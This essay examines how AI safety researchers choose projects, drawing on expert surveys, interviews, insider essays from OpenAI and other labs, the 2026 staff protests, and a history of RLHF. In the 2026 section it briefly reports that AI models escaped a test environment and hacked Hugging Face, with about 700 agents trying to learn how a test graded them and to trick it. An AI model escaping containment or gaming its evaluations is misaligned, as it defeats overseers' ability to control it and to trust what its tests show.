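AE Studio also asked which kinds of alignment research were promising. Respondents favoured interpretability and tests of models' abilities and behaviour. They were less keen on methods for controlling what models do, even less keen on using AI to solve alignment, and least keen on theoretical work. This time they predicted one another's views accurately, so pluralistic ignorance does not explain the ranking. MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, reported similar priorities among its applicants and mentors.

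Even so, respondents generally doubted that current research was on track to solve alignment, or that it covered the plausible approaches well. Both opinions can be reasonable, since each researcher may work on the most promising approach available while wishing that somebody else would try the others, much like the chemists in Kitcher's model. AE Studio suspects that testing and interpretability are popular partly because progress in them is quick, measurable and prestigious. Respondents did not say so in their ratings, and AE Studio has a stake in the matter because it works on neglected approaches. In written comments, however, some respondents described the field as insular and too influenced by a few thought leaders, which suggests that informal influence plays a part.

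*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) later asked experts to rate safety research in much finer detail, dividing technical work on AI reliability and security into 105 areas. Of the 515 researchers invited, 53 responded between December 2024 and March 2025. They chose the fields they knew and rated areas within them from 1 to 5 on importance and tractability. *Importance* meant that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. *Tractability* meant that another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. Each area's score for promise was the product of its two average ratings.

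Enough people rated 76 of the areas to rank them. The table shows some that bear on neglected or overrated work.

| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 1 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 4 |
| Measuring how several AI systems behave together | 4.43 | 4.14 | 7 |
| Controlling models that may be untrustworthy | 4.00 | 4.25 | 15 |
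| Restricting access to models and securing their interfaces | 4.75 | 2.75 | 44 |
| Analysing features and circuits inside models | 3.43 | 3.17 | 60 |
| Training models on feedback from other AI systems | 3.10 | 2.80 | 69 |
| Studying the mathematics of how training finds a solution | 2.00 | 2.33 | 76 |

Frontier labs had hardly published on some of the highly rated areas. Delaney and colleagues had found no lab papers on control or on the risks of AI systems interacting, in data that ended a few months before this survey began. Training on AI feedback, which can also make a product more helpful, was rated near the bottom. The experts' priorities differed from the labs' published output, partly as a commercial or capabilities bias would predict. But O'Brien and colleagues asked about the benefit of extra money, so an area where labs already spent heavily could score low on tractability without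 being overrated. The importance rating, which did not depend on current spending, is better evidence here, and it was close to neutral for AI feedback.

The top-ranked area also risks advancing capabilities. One respondent worried that learning to forecast new abilities would help people build them, which could cancel out the safety benefit. An expert without a commercial motive can therefore sincerely rank capability-adjacent work as the top safety priority.

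These rankings are fragile. Only three people rated the importance of the top area, and all gave it a 5. If one of them had given it a 3, the area would have dropped to sixth. Respondents also rated the fields they knew best, and people rarely enter a field they consider pointless. The survey defined tractability in terms of *measurable* progress, which favours tests and monitoring over theory.

A ranking by experts has trouble identifying neglected areas because few experts work on them, and the most neglected areas may be missing from the ranking altogether. O'Brien and colleagues dropped 29 areas that had too few ratings, including every area under fairness, privacy, ethics and accountability. The shortage of ratings could mean that few safety researchers work on these subjects, or that those who do were less willing to answer.

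### Why researchers avoid work they value

*Studying People to Study AI* comes closer to addressing project choice, because it compares the research people do with the research they would like to do. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, and interviewed 17, about studies with human participants, such as experiments on whether people become too reliant on a chatbot. In every discipline they compared, respondents valued such studies more than they practised them.

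Respondents then rated possible obstacles from 0 (no impact) to 4 (high impact). Lack of time averaged 2.6, lack of funding 2.3 and lack of participants 1.8. Effects on their careers averaged 0.93, and effects on publication 1.0. Taken at face value, these ratings suggest that material obstacles matter much more than colleagues' approval. One interviewee said a typical computational paper costs under $1,000, while another had given up a $300,000 study of people using AI.

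But some researchers described strong pressure from the people around them. One PhD student had an adviser who mainly wanted to improve benchmark scores and build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most tasks. The student planned to "shoehorn in the things that I think are important" while making the work look like an ordinary AI doctorate. Another interviewee, in a highly theoretical group, avoided human studies because she feared that colleagues would dismiss them as women's research.

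The low average for career effects could be accurate if pressure of this kind is severe but rare. It could also be too low, because it is easier to admit to lacking time than to dropping an important topic for the sake of a career. Survey designers sometimes reduce this bias with a *list experiment*, which doesn't require anyone to admit to the embarrassing behavior individually. They show half the respondents four harmless statements and the other half the same four plus an embarrassing one, and ask only how many are true. If the averages are 1.8 and 2.2, about 40% of people accept the embarrassing statement. None of the surveys described here used this method.

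Familiarity with a method also influenced what respondents thought of it. Technical researchers collaborated less across disciplines than the others, and they saw less advantage than social researchers did in using human studies to tackle four risks from AI. Some disliked the messiness of data about people, and one thought qualitative evidence might be easier to manipulate than numbers. These attitudes could reflect a peer norm, but they could also reflect research taste acquired through training, or a fair judgement that many human studies are badly designed. Interviewees from several disciplines complained about poor design.

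Bo and colleagues recruited mainly from attendees of a conference on safe and ethical AI, and about 71% of their respondents worked in universities. Only one of the 17 interviewees worked in industry. Lab researchers have more money and no PhD adviser, so the balance between material obstacles and social pressure could be quite different for them. Many of the interviewees had experience with human research, which may have made them more inclined to complain that others undervalue it.

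### Beliefs inside and outside the labs

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) spoke to more people from frontier labs. They wanted to know whether researchers expect AI to take over AI research and then improve itself faster and faster, a scenario known as an *intelligence explosion*. They invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 in August and September 2025, for 40 to 60 minutes each.

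Field and colleagues found seven of their 25 interviewees through literature searches for phrases such as "recursive self-improvement", and eight through workshops at leading machine-learning conferences. They found the other ten through professional contacts and by asking interviewees to suggest people, including some who might disagree with them. Seven interviewees worked at frontier labs, four had left one, and nine were academics. The rest worked for other companies or non-profits.

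Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. People who worry about this may have been more willing to spend an hour discussing it. If they were twice as likely as others to accept the invitation, the true share among those invited would be about 67%, not 80%. Snowball recruitment can distort the result further because people tend to recommend others they already talk to.

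Field alone read the transcripts and developed the categories for sorting what people said. To group interviewees for the charts, the team gave each transcript separately to Anthropic's model Claude, which could answer "unsure". They did not measure how closely a second human reader would have agreed, and the categories seem to affect the results. In one count, 17 of the 25 interviewees expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the most capable research systems for themselves. In another, only half of the 20 who gave a clear answer expected labs to keep such models internal. The two counts may define the prediction differently.

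Most researchers at frontier labs saw a fairly clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Everyone interviewed at a frontier lab reported regular discussions of self-improving AI at work, and one said that leaders raised the dangers themselves and encouraged staff to think about them. Academics described the opposite, with one PhD student saying that anyone who brought up such scenarios risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A lab researcher thought academics feared for their funding.

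This is good evidence that the two settings reward different kinds of talk, but weaker evidence that colleagues changed anyone's mind. When leaders encourage a conversation and colleagues join in, outsiders can't tell a peer norm from a management signal. Interviewees also offered explanations that involve neither. A researcher who had left a lab thought that people inside were convinced by seeing progress first-hand, after repeatedly watching sceptical predictions fail. More sceptical interviewees said that labs had a reason to exaggerate because they answer to investors.

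Interviewees at labs also said that "deep believers" often leave academia to join labs. This selection alone could produce a large divide, even if nobody changed their mind. Suppose that 20 of every 100 academics expect an intelligence explosion. If 30% of the believers and 5% of the others join a lab, the lab recruits six believers and four sceptics. Its new staff are then 60% believers, compared with 20% in the original group.

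If selection explained everything, recruits would already hold these views on their first day and would keep them after leaving. The four former lab researchers had mixed views about how clear the path was. Their belief may have faded once they were away from their colleagues, or they may have left because they had never fully shared it. Interviewing people once cannot distinguish between these possibilities, and four people are too few anyway. Some interviewees also found more scepticism in Germany, Britain and China than in Silicon Valley, so differences in views between a San Francisco lab and a German university could reflect location as well as the work people do there.

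A strong belief in self-improving AI does not determine which projects a safety researcher should choose. One believer might conclude that safety work should stay well away from anything that speeds up AI research, while another might want to build an automated safety researcher, a capability-adjacent project, as soon as possible. Field and colleagues studied beliefs rather than project choice. They began each interview by asking what had brought the person to their research and what motivated them, but they report none of the answers.

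Confidentiality limits what lab staff can tell interviewers. Field and colleagues kept participants anonymous and let them review their quotes before publication. These protections probably encouraged candour about colleagues and employers, but they would not allow anyone to describe an unreleased project or explain why a manager had stopped one. General beliefs are safer to discuss, so interviews with lab staff will tend to produce more evidence about beliefs than about decisions.

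### Fieldwork in and around the companies

In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Sanna Ali and colleagues found that staff promoting AI ethics inside technology companies struggled to get attention for it in organisations built around product launches. Companies rewarded progress on metrics, and ethical improvements were hard to measure. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the working relationships these staff depended on. People who raised problems often did so at considerable personal risk, especially if they came from marginalised groups.

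Most of these obstacles came from management and product schedules rather than colleagues' tastes. The rewards for progress on metrics fit Holmström and Milgrom's model. A safety team at a frontier lab may not face the same obstacles, because it may have more standing than an ethics specialist in a product group. But a team that did could move towards measurable, product-friendly work even if every colleague privately admired the alternative.

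The journalist Jasmine Sun attends the AI industry's parties and conferences in San Francisco, and has held long off-the-record conversations with researchers at frontier labs, some of them friends and others strangers. In a podcast recorded in June 2026, Sun told Zershaaneh Qureshi that when asked what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old, almost all the researchers had no idea and said that many jobs would disappear. They kept building AI anyway, for reasons that included optimism about its benefits, a belief that it was coming whatever they did, and a wish to secure their own future before automation created a "permanent underclass".

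The last motive, fear of being left behind, is financial rather than a matter of enthusiasm or peer norms. It gives researchers a reason to work wherever the pay is highest, even on problems they find dull.

Sun also found a strong status ranking in which people rose by building something disruptive. "Doomer", a label for someone who thinks AI may end in catastrophe, had become an insult for anyone who wanted to slow AI down or regulate it. Sun thinks this ranking discourages impressionable young people from going into safety. Qureshi adds in a summary that technical safety research seems better protected than other cautious work, partly because pioneers such as Geoffrey Hinton have warned about the dangers.

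Sun's account seems to conflict with lab staff's reports to Field and colleagues that their leaders welcomed talk of danger. Both could be true if people can discuss a catastrophe freely but lose respect when they propose to build more slowly. That peer norm would give safety researchers a reason to prefer work close to capabilities research, such as a better training method, over projects that might delay a release. Sun's account makes the norm plausible, but its effect on project choice is an inference. People may speak more frankly off the record than in a formal interview, but nobody else can check what they said, and those who talk freely to a journalist may not be typical of their lab.

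Safety research has its own status system, much of it outside the companies. Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* that effective altruism, longtermism (the view that the distant future matters greatly) and the study of existential risk have drawn several groups into one community with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They examine how its members recruit and persuade through web forums, career advice, AI forecasts, research papers and prize competitions. Their opening example is an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads the forums, decides to work on risks from AI, and then takes a job building language models at a technology company.

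In this example, the student has absorbed the community's ideas about which problems matter before meeting any colleagues at the company. A survey on the first day of work would correctly record a sincere belief, and a study of hiring would correctly record a selection effect, but peers outside the company would already have shaped the student's choice. So even a view that a researcher put on record before joining a lab may come from peers in the wider community from which the lab recruits.

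The community's money can have a similar effect. One participant in the study by Bo and colleagues said of a conference meant to bring safety and ethics researchers together that "the safety groups have money and presence". A young researcher who takes up work the community funds may be responding to grants, to admiration or to the arguments of the people who give out both. Ahmed and colleagues describe community-building and producing knowledge as reinforcing each other, so it is hard to separate these three influences by interviewing people already inside the community.

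## What insiders say about status, freedom and reward

Few surveys cover how lab researchers choose their projects, but several people who have worked at frontier labs have voluntarily described it. Most of them worked at OpenAI, so their accounts may not apply to other labs.

### How a problem finds a researcher

The fullest description is Calvin French-Owen's *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025). French-Owen, who had founded a software company, joined OpenAI in May 2024, helped build its coding agent, Codex, and published the essay three weeks after leaving. He found OpenAI to be bottom-up, especially in research. When he first asked about the plan for the next quarter, colleagues told him there wasn't one, though OpenAI had one by the time he wrote. Small groups began projects without asking permission. Three or four prototypes of Codex were circulating before the company decided to launch it.

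The leader of the Codex team used to tell French-Owen to think of each researcher as a "mini-executive". Researchers liked to work on their own ideas and see what came of them, so anyone who wanted help with a problem had to make it hard to resist. French-Owen calls this "nerd-sniping", programmers' slang for distracting a clever person with a puzzle, and says that most research at OpenAI happened this way. If people thought a problem was boring or already "solved", they probably wouldn't work on it.

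Together, these remarks describe how enthusiasm and colleagues' opinions can determine which projects go ahead without anyone giving an order. A researcher hears about a problem and finds it interesting enough to try. Most ideas start as small experiments, so the first attempt needs little compute. If the results look promising, colleagues join and form a team. Research managers then combine several of these efforts in a bigger training run. OpenAI has mostly promoted people for having good ideas and carrying them out, so the people whose projects succeed go on to judge what looks promising.

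Most dull problems drop out before any manager sees them. Suppose researchers know of 100 exciting ideas and 100 dull ones, all equally useful. They try 60 of the exciting ideas and 12 of the dull ones, and managers then adopt a quarter of those tried in each group. The lab ends up with 15 exciting projects and 3 dull ones, yet anyone who audited the managers' decisions would find no bias.

This process doesn't inherently favour capabilities research, because a puzzle about a model's inner workings can interest a researcher as much as one about training. But it may lead researchers to neglect repetitive safety work, such as running the same checks on every new model. They may also neglect safety problems that seem solved because a method works on today's models, even though it may fail on more capable ones. French-Owen gives no examples of neglected problems, so his essay can't show how often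 this happens to safety work.

French-Owen was also a product engineer rather than a safety researcher, and he left on good terms. Even Codex was only partly a bottom-up project. In November 2024 OpenAI had set a goal of launching a coding agent in 2025, so the people building prototypes without permission were working on something executives already wanted. When the team needed experienced engineers to meet its launch date, ChatGPT's managers supplied two the next day. A safety project that threatened to delay a launch would be a harder test of the freedom he describes.

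### The pull of discovery

Researchers can stay enthusiastic about work they believe is dangerous. In 2015 the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked Geoffrey Hinton, then working part-time at Google, why he did AI research if he expected governments to use it to terrorise people. Hinton replied that he could give the usual arguments, but that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". Raffi Khatchadourian, who reported the exchange in The New Yorker, likened the reply to a remark by J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory while it developed the atomic bomb. Oppenheimer told a government hearing in 1954 that when scientists see something "technically sweet", they go ahead, and argue about what to do with it only after it works.

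Hinton's remark is more believable because he made himself look worse by not using the usual arguments. But he also thought AI as capable as people was decades away, so he was not weighing the pleasure of discovery against a danger he expected soon. One person's motive also doesn't show how common that motive is. French-Owen, who also compares the early OpenAI to Los Alamos, thought everyone he met at OpenAI was trying to do the right thing.

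In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, recalls being worried by the first results, in mid-2023, that made his team confident they could scale up the training of reasoning models. He and a colleague stayed at the office that night. He writes that they thought less about benchmarks and products than about the fact that they would see machines smarter than themselves, and about how to alert people.

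OpenAI still scaled up the models. Researchers could have wanted to run the next experiment whether the results thrilled or sobered them, since those who were sobered could have wanted to understand what was coming. Pachocki was also writing three years later, in an essay that calls for extreme caution, and hindsight may have exaggerated the worry.

### Which safety work earns respect

Leo Gao, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, wrote in an exchange prompted by French-Owen's essay that "openai explicitly encourages safety work that also is useful for capabilities". Gao said that colleagues count such usefulness in a project's favour and are generally confused when told that safety work should preferably *not* advance capabilities.

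Others have since repeated a stronger version, in which Gao says OpenAI "heavily biases" its safety work this way. Gao described encouragement and approval, and did not suggest that OpenAI forbids other kinds of safety work.

The company's encouragement is management direction, but the confusion looks more like a peer norm, since people who are confused by an objection have probably not heard it often. They may also have a good reason for their view, because a company is more likely to adopt a safety method that also improves its product. Ren and colleagues would reply that companies will work on such methods anyway.

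Gao expects to be penalized for working on what seems most important in the long run: "I'll get promoed less and be viewed as less cool". Managers control promotions and colleagues decide who is cool, so Gao's account points to both groups, though it doesn't show which matters more. Gao does the work anyway, but admits to being unusually willing to ignore incentives. Gao guesses that these incentives would make OpenAI a much less pleasant place for most people to work on preventing an AI catastrophe.

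Gao's account is strong evidence that the pressure exists, because Gao was a current employee describing colleagues' reactions first-hand and had little to gain by criticising the company's rewards. It is weaker evidence that the pressure changes what people do, because the one researcher whose response we know about did not give in.

Gao also reports never having met resistance to publishing research that draws attention to existential risk, and says that OpenAI does little research on the subject but publishes most of it. A former employee replied that they had met such resistance on several projects. Gao accepted that the company had probably blocked other people and that luck might explain the difference.

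Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about the risks of very powerful AI, and that communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was fit to publish. That kind of control could discourage researchers from a topic even if all their colleagues admired it.

French-Owen, who worked outside the safety teams, gives an account that fits Gao's. He found more people working on safety than he thought the company's critics would lead readers to expect. But he saw more attention to practical risks, such as hate speech, self-harm and help with biological weapons, than to theoretical ones, such as an AI that seeks power. Work on the practical risks can make a product easier to sell, so it counts as capability-adjacent. It also protects current users, so researchers may choose it without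 thinking about sales or status.

Some safety researchers defend the way labs treat them as a fair trade. They argue that capabilities researchers hate it when a safety review delays a release, but mind much less if a safety team takes 5% of the compute and stays out of their way. At a frontier lab, 5% is an enormous amount of compute, so the safety team can do a lot of good with it, and the company gets some favourable publicity. Critics answer that a safety team that never slows anything down mostly protects the company's reputation. They cite the Superalignment team, which OpenAI promised a fifth of its compute and then dissolved.

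Both sides of that argument agree that delay causes the most resentment. This suggests a slightly different pressure from the one Gao describes. A safety researcher who wanted to stay on good terms with colleagues could work on something of no use to the product, as long as it never delayed a release. Jasmine Sun's report that "doomer" had become an insult in San Francisco also suggests this pressure.

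David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with its major launches, and resigned in autumn 2026 after three and a half years. In The Atlantic he blamed a culture of "unimpeded optimism" about solving problems as they arise, according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*. He thought the moment required a humility that does not come naturally to people who have succeeded through extreme confidence.

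Such optimism could affect which projects people choose, because anyone who expects to fix problems as they appear has little reason to spend a year preparing for them. French-Owen praised some of the same habits, including OpenAI's "bias to action" and its willingness to change direction quickly. Two people with opposite opinions of the company therefore largely agree about how it behaves.

Robinson also wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. If so, hiring may explain part of the culture. People with that experience might have admired slow, repetitive checking. In Brock and Durlauf's model, a group with more varied preferences is less likely to get stuck in one norm. But much of Robinson's complaint was about the rush from one launch to the next, and executives decide when to launch. OpenAI replied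 that it was working more with outside evaluators, trying to catch bad behaviour earlier in training, and pausing training or holding back models when necessary.

### Direction from above

A February 2026 Financial Times report, republished by The Irish Times, gives more evidence of executives' influence. Ten current and former employees said OpenAI had moved resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT. Teams that made image and video generators felt neglected, and one person said the company had wound down other projects unrelated to language models.

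A former senior employee said that OpenAI was willing in theory to do other kinds of research, but made it so hard to get resources that "you always felt like a second-class citizen". Another person said that work outside the central teams had become increasingly political. The low status that the former employee described followed from decisions about resources. Someone who joined later would notice that the most respected people worked on language models, and might assume that this reflected the researchers' own taste.

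These complaints are compatible with the freedom French-Owen described. Researchers can start a small experiment without permission, but they need credits from executives to test the idea properly. French-Owen was working on a language-model product, and he left several months before the Financial Times published its report. Freedom at OpenAI therefore seems to depend partly on how close a project is to the main models. That gives safety researchers a reason to work on those models even if nobody tells them to. But much of the danger also comes from the main models, so a researcher who cared only about safety might make the same choice.

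Two departures in the report show more direct control over what people worked on, and neither sounds like a case of a researcher following colleagues' enthusiasm. Andrea Vallone, who led OpenAI's model policy research on how its models should behave, left for Anthropic. People familiar with her exit said that OpenAI had given her an "impossible" mission, to protect the mental health of users who were becoming attached to ChatGPT. Tom Cunningham, an economist, left after suggesting that OpenAI was straying from impartial research towards work that promoted the company.

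The report relies heavily on anonymous sources, several of them former employees, and people who lost a contest for resources may see politics where others see a scientific judgement. Mark Chen rejected the report's account of OpenAI and said that using research in products improves the science by bringing faster feedback. If his researchers agree, some will choose work close to the product because they sincerely believe it makes for better science.

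Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has been open about steering its research. In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), he writes that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematical research by focusing on it more, but does not prioritize this because it considers automated alignment research and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves, more urgent. Alex Wei's mathematics project, which began with one researcher's interest, shows that people at OpenAI could pursue a subject that Pachocki later ranked lower.

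Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the labs closely, objects that building an automated alignment researcher looks very similar to building AI that improves itself. He would rather see AI get better at mathematics or medicine. Pachocki defends building an automated researcher by arguing that alignment work must go faster, that AI progress may also have to slow down, and that AI will eventually have to do much of the alignment research.

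A safety researcher at OpenAI who joins this effort may be following a declared company priority, may believe Pachocki's argument, or may be excited to build something that does science. All three motives favour the same project, so the choice alone reveals very little about why they joined. If leaders dropped the priority, a researcher who kept proposing the project would probably be acting on belief or excitement.

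### Who speaks and who keeps quiet

In September 2026, Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies what AI systems can do and what motivates them, published video interviews on frominside.ai with 12 people who worked or had worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. Palisade acknowledges that the sample is not representative, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. It approached people through its own contacts, and those who agreed mostly had something to say. Safety team members are over-represented, and only one of the 12 had worked at Anthropic. Palisade had recorded ten more interviews but had not yet published them.

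The effect of such a sample depends on the question. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about one half. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. In a larger survey by the research group AI Impacts, 1,489 people gave an average of 18% and a median of 10% for extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss. Only about a tenth of those invited took part. Compared with these figures, Nanda's answer is fairly ordinary, while Irving's is well above both the average and the median.

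Nanda said that he would leave if he did not believe his work directly reduced the risks. This may well be true, but then interviews with current staff will find almost nobody who doubts the value of their work, because the doubters will have left. People who stay also have an incentive to keep believing in its value. According to Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale*, Mary Phuong, also of Google DeepMind, told viewers to be suspicious of what she said because the lab paid her.

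People who have left a lab are freer to criticise it, but they may want to justify leaving, and their criticism can be vague. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a letter saying he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) notes that he did not specify why he was leaving. The letter suggests that people at Anthropic feel pressure too, but the pressure could have come from customers, executives, colleagues or Sharma's own ambitions.

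Capabilities researchers who enjoy their work have little reason to write essays about it or call a journalist. Their silence matters because they are the colleagues whose admiration supposedly draws safety teams towards capabilities. Secrecy also limits what insiders can say, as it did in Field and colleagues' interviews. French-Owen could not tell people in detail what he was working on.

None of these people says they changed projects because colleagues admired another one. Gao felt the pressure and resisted it, and Vallone's mission came from the company. People who did give in might not want to admit it, or might not have noticed, because someone whose interests shifted gradually would remember only being interested in the work. Their silence is therefore weak evidence against peer influence, but we still lack a first-hand account of the crucial step from feeling pressure to changing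 a project.

### The protests of 2026

In 2026 many lab employees began to say in public that AI was advancing too fast. In July, OpenAI disclosed that the models that hacked Hugging Face had first escaped from a test environment. According to SMARTmania, outside investigators found that about 700 AI agents had joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test would grade them and then to trick it. A week after the disclosure, the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. More than 1,000 employees of AI companies backed the letter.

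Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, publicly resigned from Anthropic in September, writing that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". The New York Times spoke to a dozen employees across the industry about the aftermath, in a report that The Irish Times republished. "It's what we've all been saying," one Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat. Another said Coxon had taken the group chat public, and that this was a good thing.

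Others soon followed. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that companies needed to slow down, and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he was worried AI would kill us all. Staff also urged their executives to pause development.

The chats show that some employees had been more worried than they were willing to say in public. Members of a chat knew what the others thought, so this was not pluralistic ignorance among them. They could still have misjudged colleagues outside the chat, or feared their managers or the public. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that lobbies for AI regulation, said people had been scared of seeming too alarmist.

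One resignation can set off many statements even if nobody changes their mind. Ten researchers might privately want a slowdown but differ in how many others must speak before they will. If one speaks regardless, another speaks once one person has, a third once two have, and so on, all ten end up speaking. If the first keeps quiet, nobody speaks, although all ten still want a slowdown. The speed of the change in September is therefore weak evidence of how much private opinion had moved.

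Some researchers had probably changed their minds as well. Coxon said that incidents such as the Hugging Face hack had made him more concerned, and that his decision was mostly a gradual emotional process that eventually "snapped". The order of events shows that company leaders were also making it safer to speak.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who acted |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face hack makes the news | Company |
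| 28 July | *Pacing the Frontier* appears | Staff |
| 29 July | News that OpenAI and Anthropic formally back a plan to slow AI that writes its own code | Companies |
| 6 September | Pachocki publishes *An Alien Mind* | Company leader |
| 8 September | Coxon announces his resignation, and colleagues begin to speak out | Staff |
| 12 September | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for slower progress, and Altman quickly agrees | Company leaders |
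| 1 October | OpenAI fires three employees, alleging that they mishandled sensitive information | Company |

The news of 29 July comes from press coverage listed by *Anthropic's AI Went on a Hacking RAMPAGE* (2026), from Doom Debates, a podcast about AI risk. If that coverage is right, the companies supported slowing self-improving AI more than a month before Coxon resigned. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for extreme caution two days before the resignation, so an OpenAI employee who then said "slow down" was agreeing with him. At Anthropic, Hubinger spoke four days before Amodei published his essay, so the essay, the most prominent signal from Anthropic's leadership, cannot have prompted him. The new norm seems to have come from staff and leaders encouraging each other, with the hack giving both a reason.

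The most sought-after researchers could also speak out with less risk. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that competition for talent had pushed the largest pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars, and that an OpenAI investor thought chief executives had to take safety seriously to keep their best people. In Brock and Durlauf's terms, these researchers were leaders whom others follow. So the prestige researchers earn by building powerful models can help a campaign to slow that work, even in a lab that rewards builders more than critics.

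### Whether the research changed too

The clearest changes were in company policy. Researchers and other employees told Curi that they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with lawmakers. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a bill on independent audits in California. Its president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. Staff pressure was one of several causes. OpenAI said that its positions depended on what it saw in its own technology, and Curi adds that executives were also responding to a political backlash against AI.

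In late September, OpenAI abandoned the release of a new model after its researchers reported safety problems in internal tests, and it suspended training of its most advanced models, according to Mediafax's *Un responsabil cu siguranța de la OpenAI a demisionat*. If test results can stop a launch, the people who produce them become more important in the company. Safety testing might then attract researchers who want influence or respect, whether or not it improves the product. But colleagues who spent months on the unreleased model might resent the testers.

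There is much less evidence that researchers changed their projects. The protesters mostly asked for slower progress, stronger safeguards and regulation, and a researcher could sign *Pacing the Frontier* and continue the same experiments. Pachocki's essay calls for extreme caution but remains committed to automated alignment research, so his views on speed, at least, did not require a different safety agenda. A lab could come to respect people who want to slow down and still prefer safety work that makes its models better.

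OpenAI's count of working weeks spent on safety and alignment measures what people worked on, and it rose during 2026. But it covers several months before the hack and the letter and ends in the month Coxon resigned, so only a monthly breakdown could show whether the increase followed the protests.

The dismissals on 1 October could limit the change in what people say. OpenAI said the three employees had broken the "deep level of trust" it needs to keep its systems safe, and Curi saw the decision as a sign that the company would tolerate only limited dissent. If the employees did mishandle sensitive information, OpenAI might have fired them even in a quieter year. Colleagues who don't know the details may still become more careful and move their conversations back into private chats.

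OpenAI's suspension of training is a chance to study more directly how large models attract researchers. While those training runs are on hold, researchers cannot join them or share in the credit. If safety researchers take up slower work that is further from the product, then drop it when training resumes, a plausible reason is that the big runs are exciting and prestigious. Another is that the suspension freed up compute for the slower work, though this could not explain the change among people whose work needs hardly any compute.

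## Case history: human feedback and the first AI assistants

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) began as alignment research and helped turn language models into popular products. Researchers at OpenAI who worried about advanced AI developed RLHF, and some of them later built early assistants at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. In *What just happened?* (2026), Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, argues that prestige, deference and motivated reasoning turned their alignment research into capabilities work. Paul Christiano, who led much of the early research, still thinks that research was good for safety.

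### How RLHF works

People can often recognise a good answer even if they could not write a rule for producing one. RLHF uses their judgements to train a model. The model gives several answers to the same request, and people choose the ones they prefer. Researchers then train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict those choices. It gives each answer a score. If answers A and B score r_A and r_B, the predicted probability that a person will prefer A is

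1/(1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Finally, researchers train the original model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. They usually penalise it for changing too much, because too much training for a high score tends to produce bad answers that the reward model still scores highly.

A simpler method is *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to imitate examples of good answers. Much of the dispute over RLHF's commercial importance is about how much it adds to supervised fine-tuning.

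### Why alignment researchers took it up

Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, recalls first writing about the idea in 2015. He thought the simplest plausible way to align a powerful AI was to have people judge its actions, perhaps with help from other AI systems, and train it to act in ways they approved of. He expected basic versions to have problems because people cannot always tell whether an action will turn out well, and because a model might behave well until it could do damage too quickly for anyone to stop it.

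Ngo describes three ideas from around 2018 for fixing this, all forms of scalable oversight. In Christiano's *iterated amplification*, a person and many copies of a model split a hard problem into easier ones. In Geoffrey Irving's *debate*, two models argue and a person judges. In Jan Leike's *recursive reward modelling*, models trained with human feedback help people evaluate more capable ones. All three required AI to learn from human judgements, which are slow and expensive to collect. Before 2017, most machine-learning researchers Christiano talked to thought learning from them was impractical, as did many alignment researchers. He hoped RLHF would show it could be done, so that people would start on the harder problems.

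### From toy tasks to chatbots

Christiano joined OpenAI full-time in 2017 and eventually ran its language model alignment team (Filan, 2021). He considered testing the method with feedback from a program, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him to use human feedback straight away. The first project taught agents simple behaviours in toy environments. Irving arrived the same year, convinced that language models were the most important place to study alignment, and in 2018 he started a larger team to train them with RLHF. After Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over the team and improved the method until it seemed ready for products. Ryan Lowe then led the effort to use it in products, which resulted in InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that followed instructions.

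Meanwhile John Schulman, a reinforcement-learning specialist at OpenAI, was working on WebGPT, which could search the web. A researcher on the team around that time described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". WebGPT already had the question-and-answer format and the RLHF, and the team dropped the unreliable browsing. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and the bank UBS estimated that it had about 100 million monthly users two months later.

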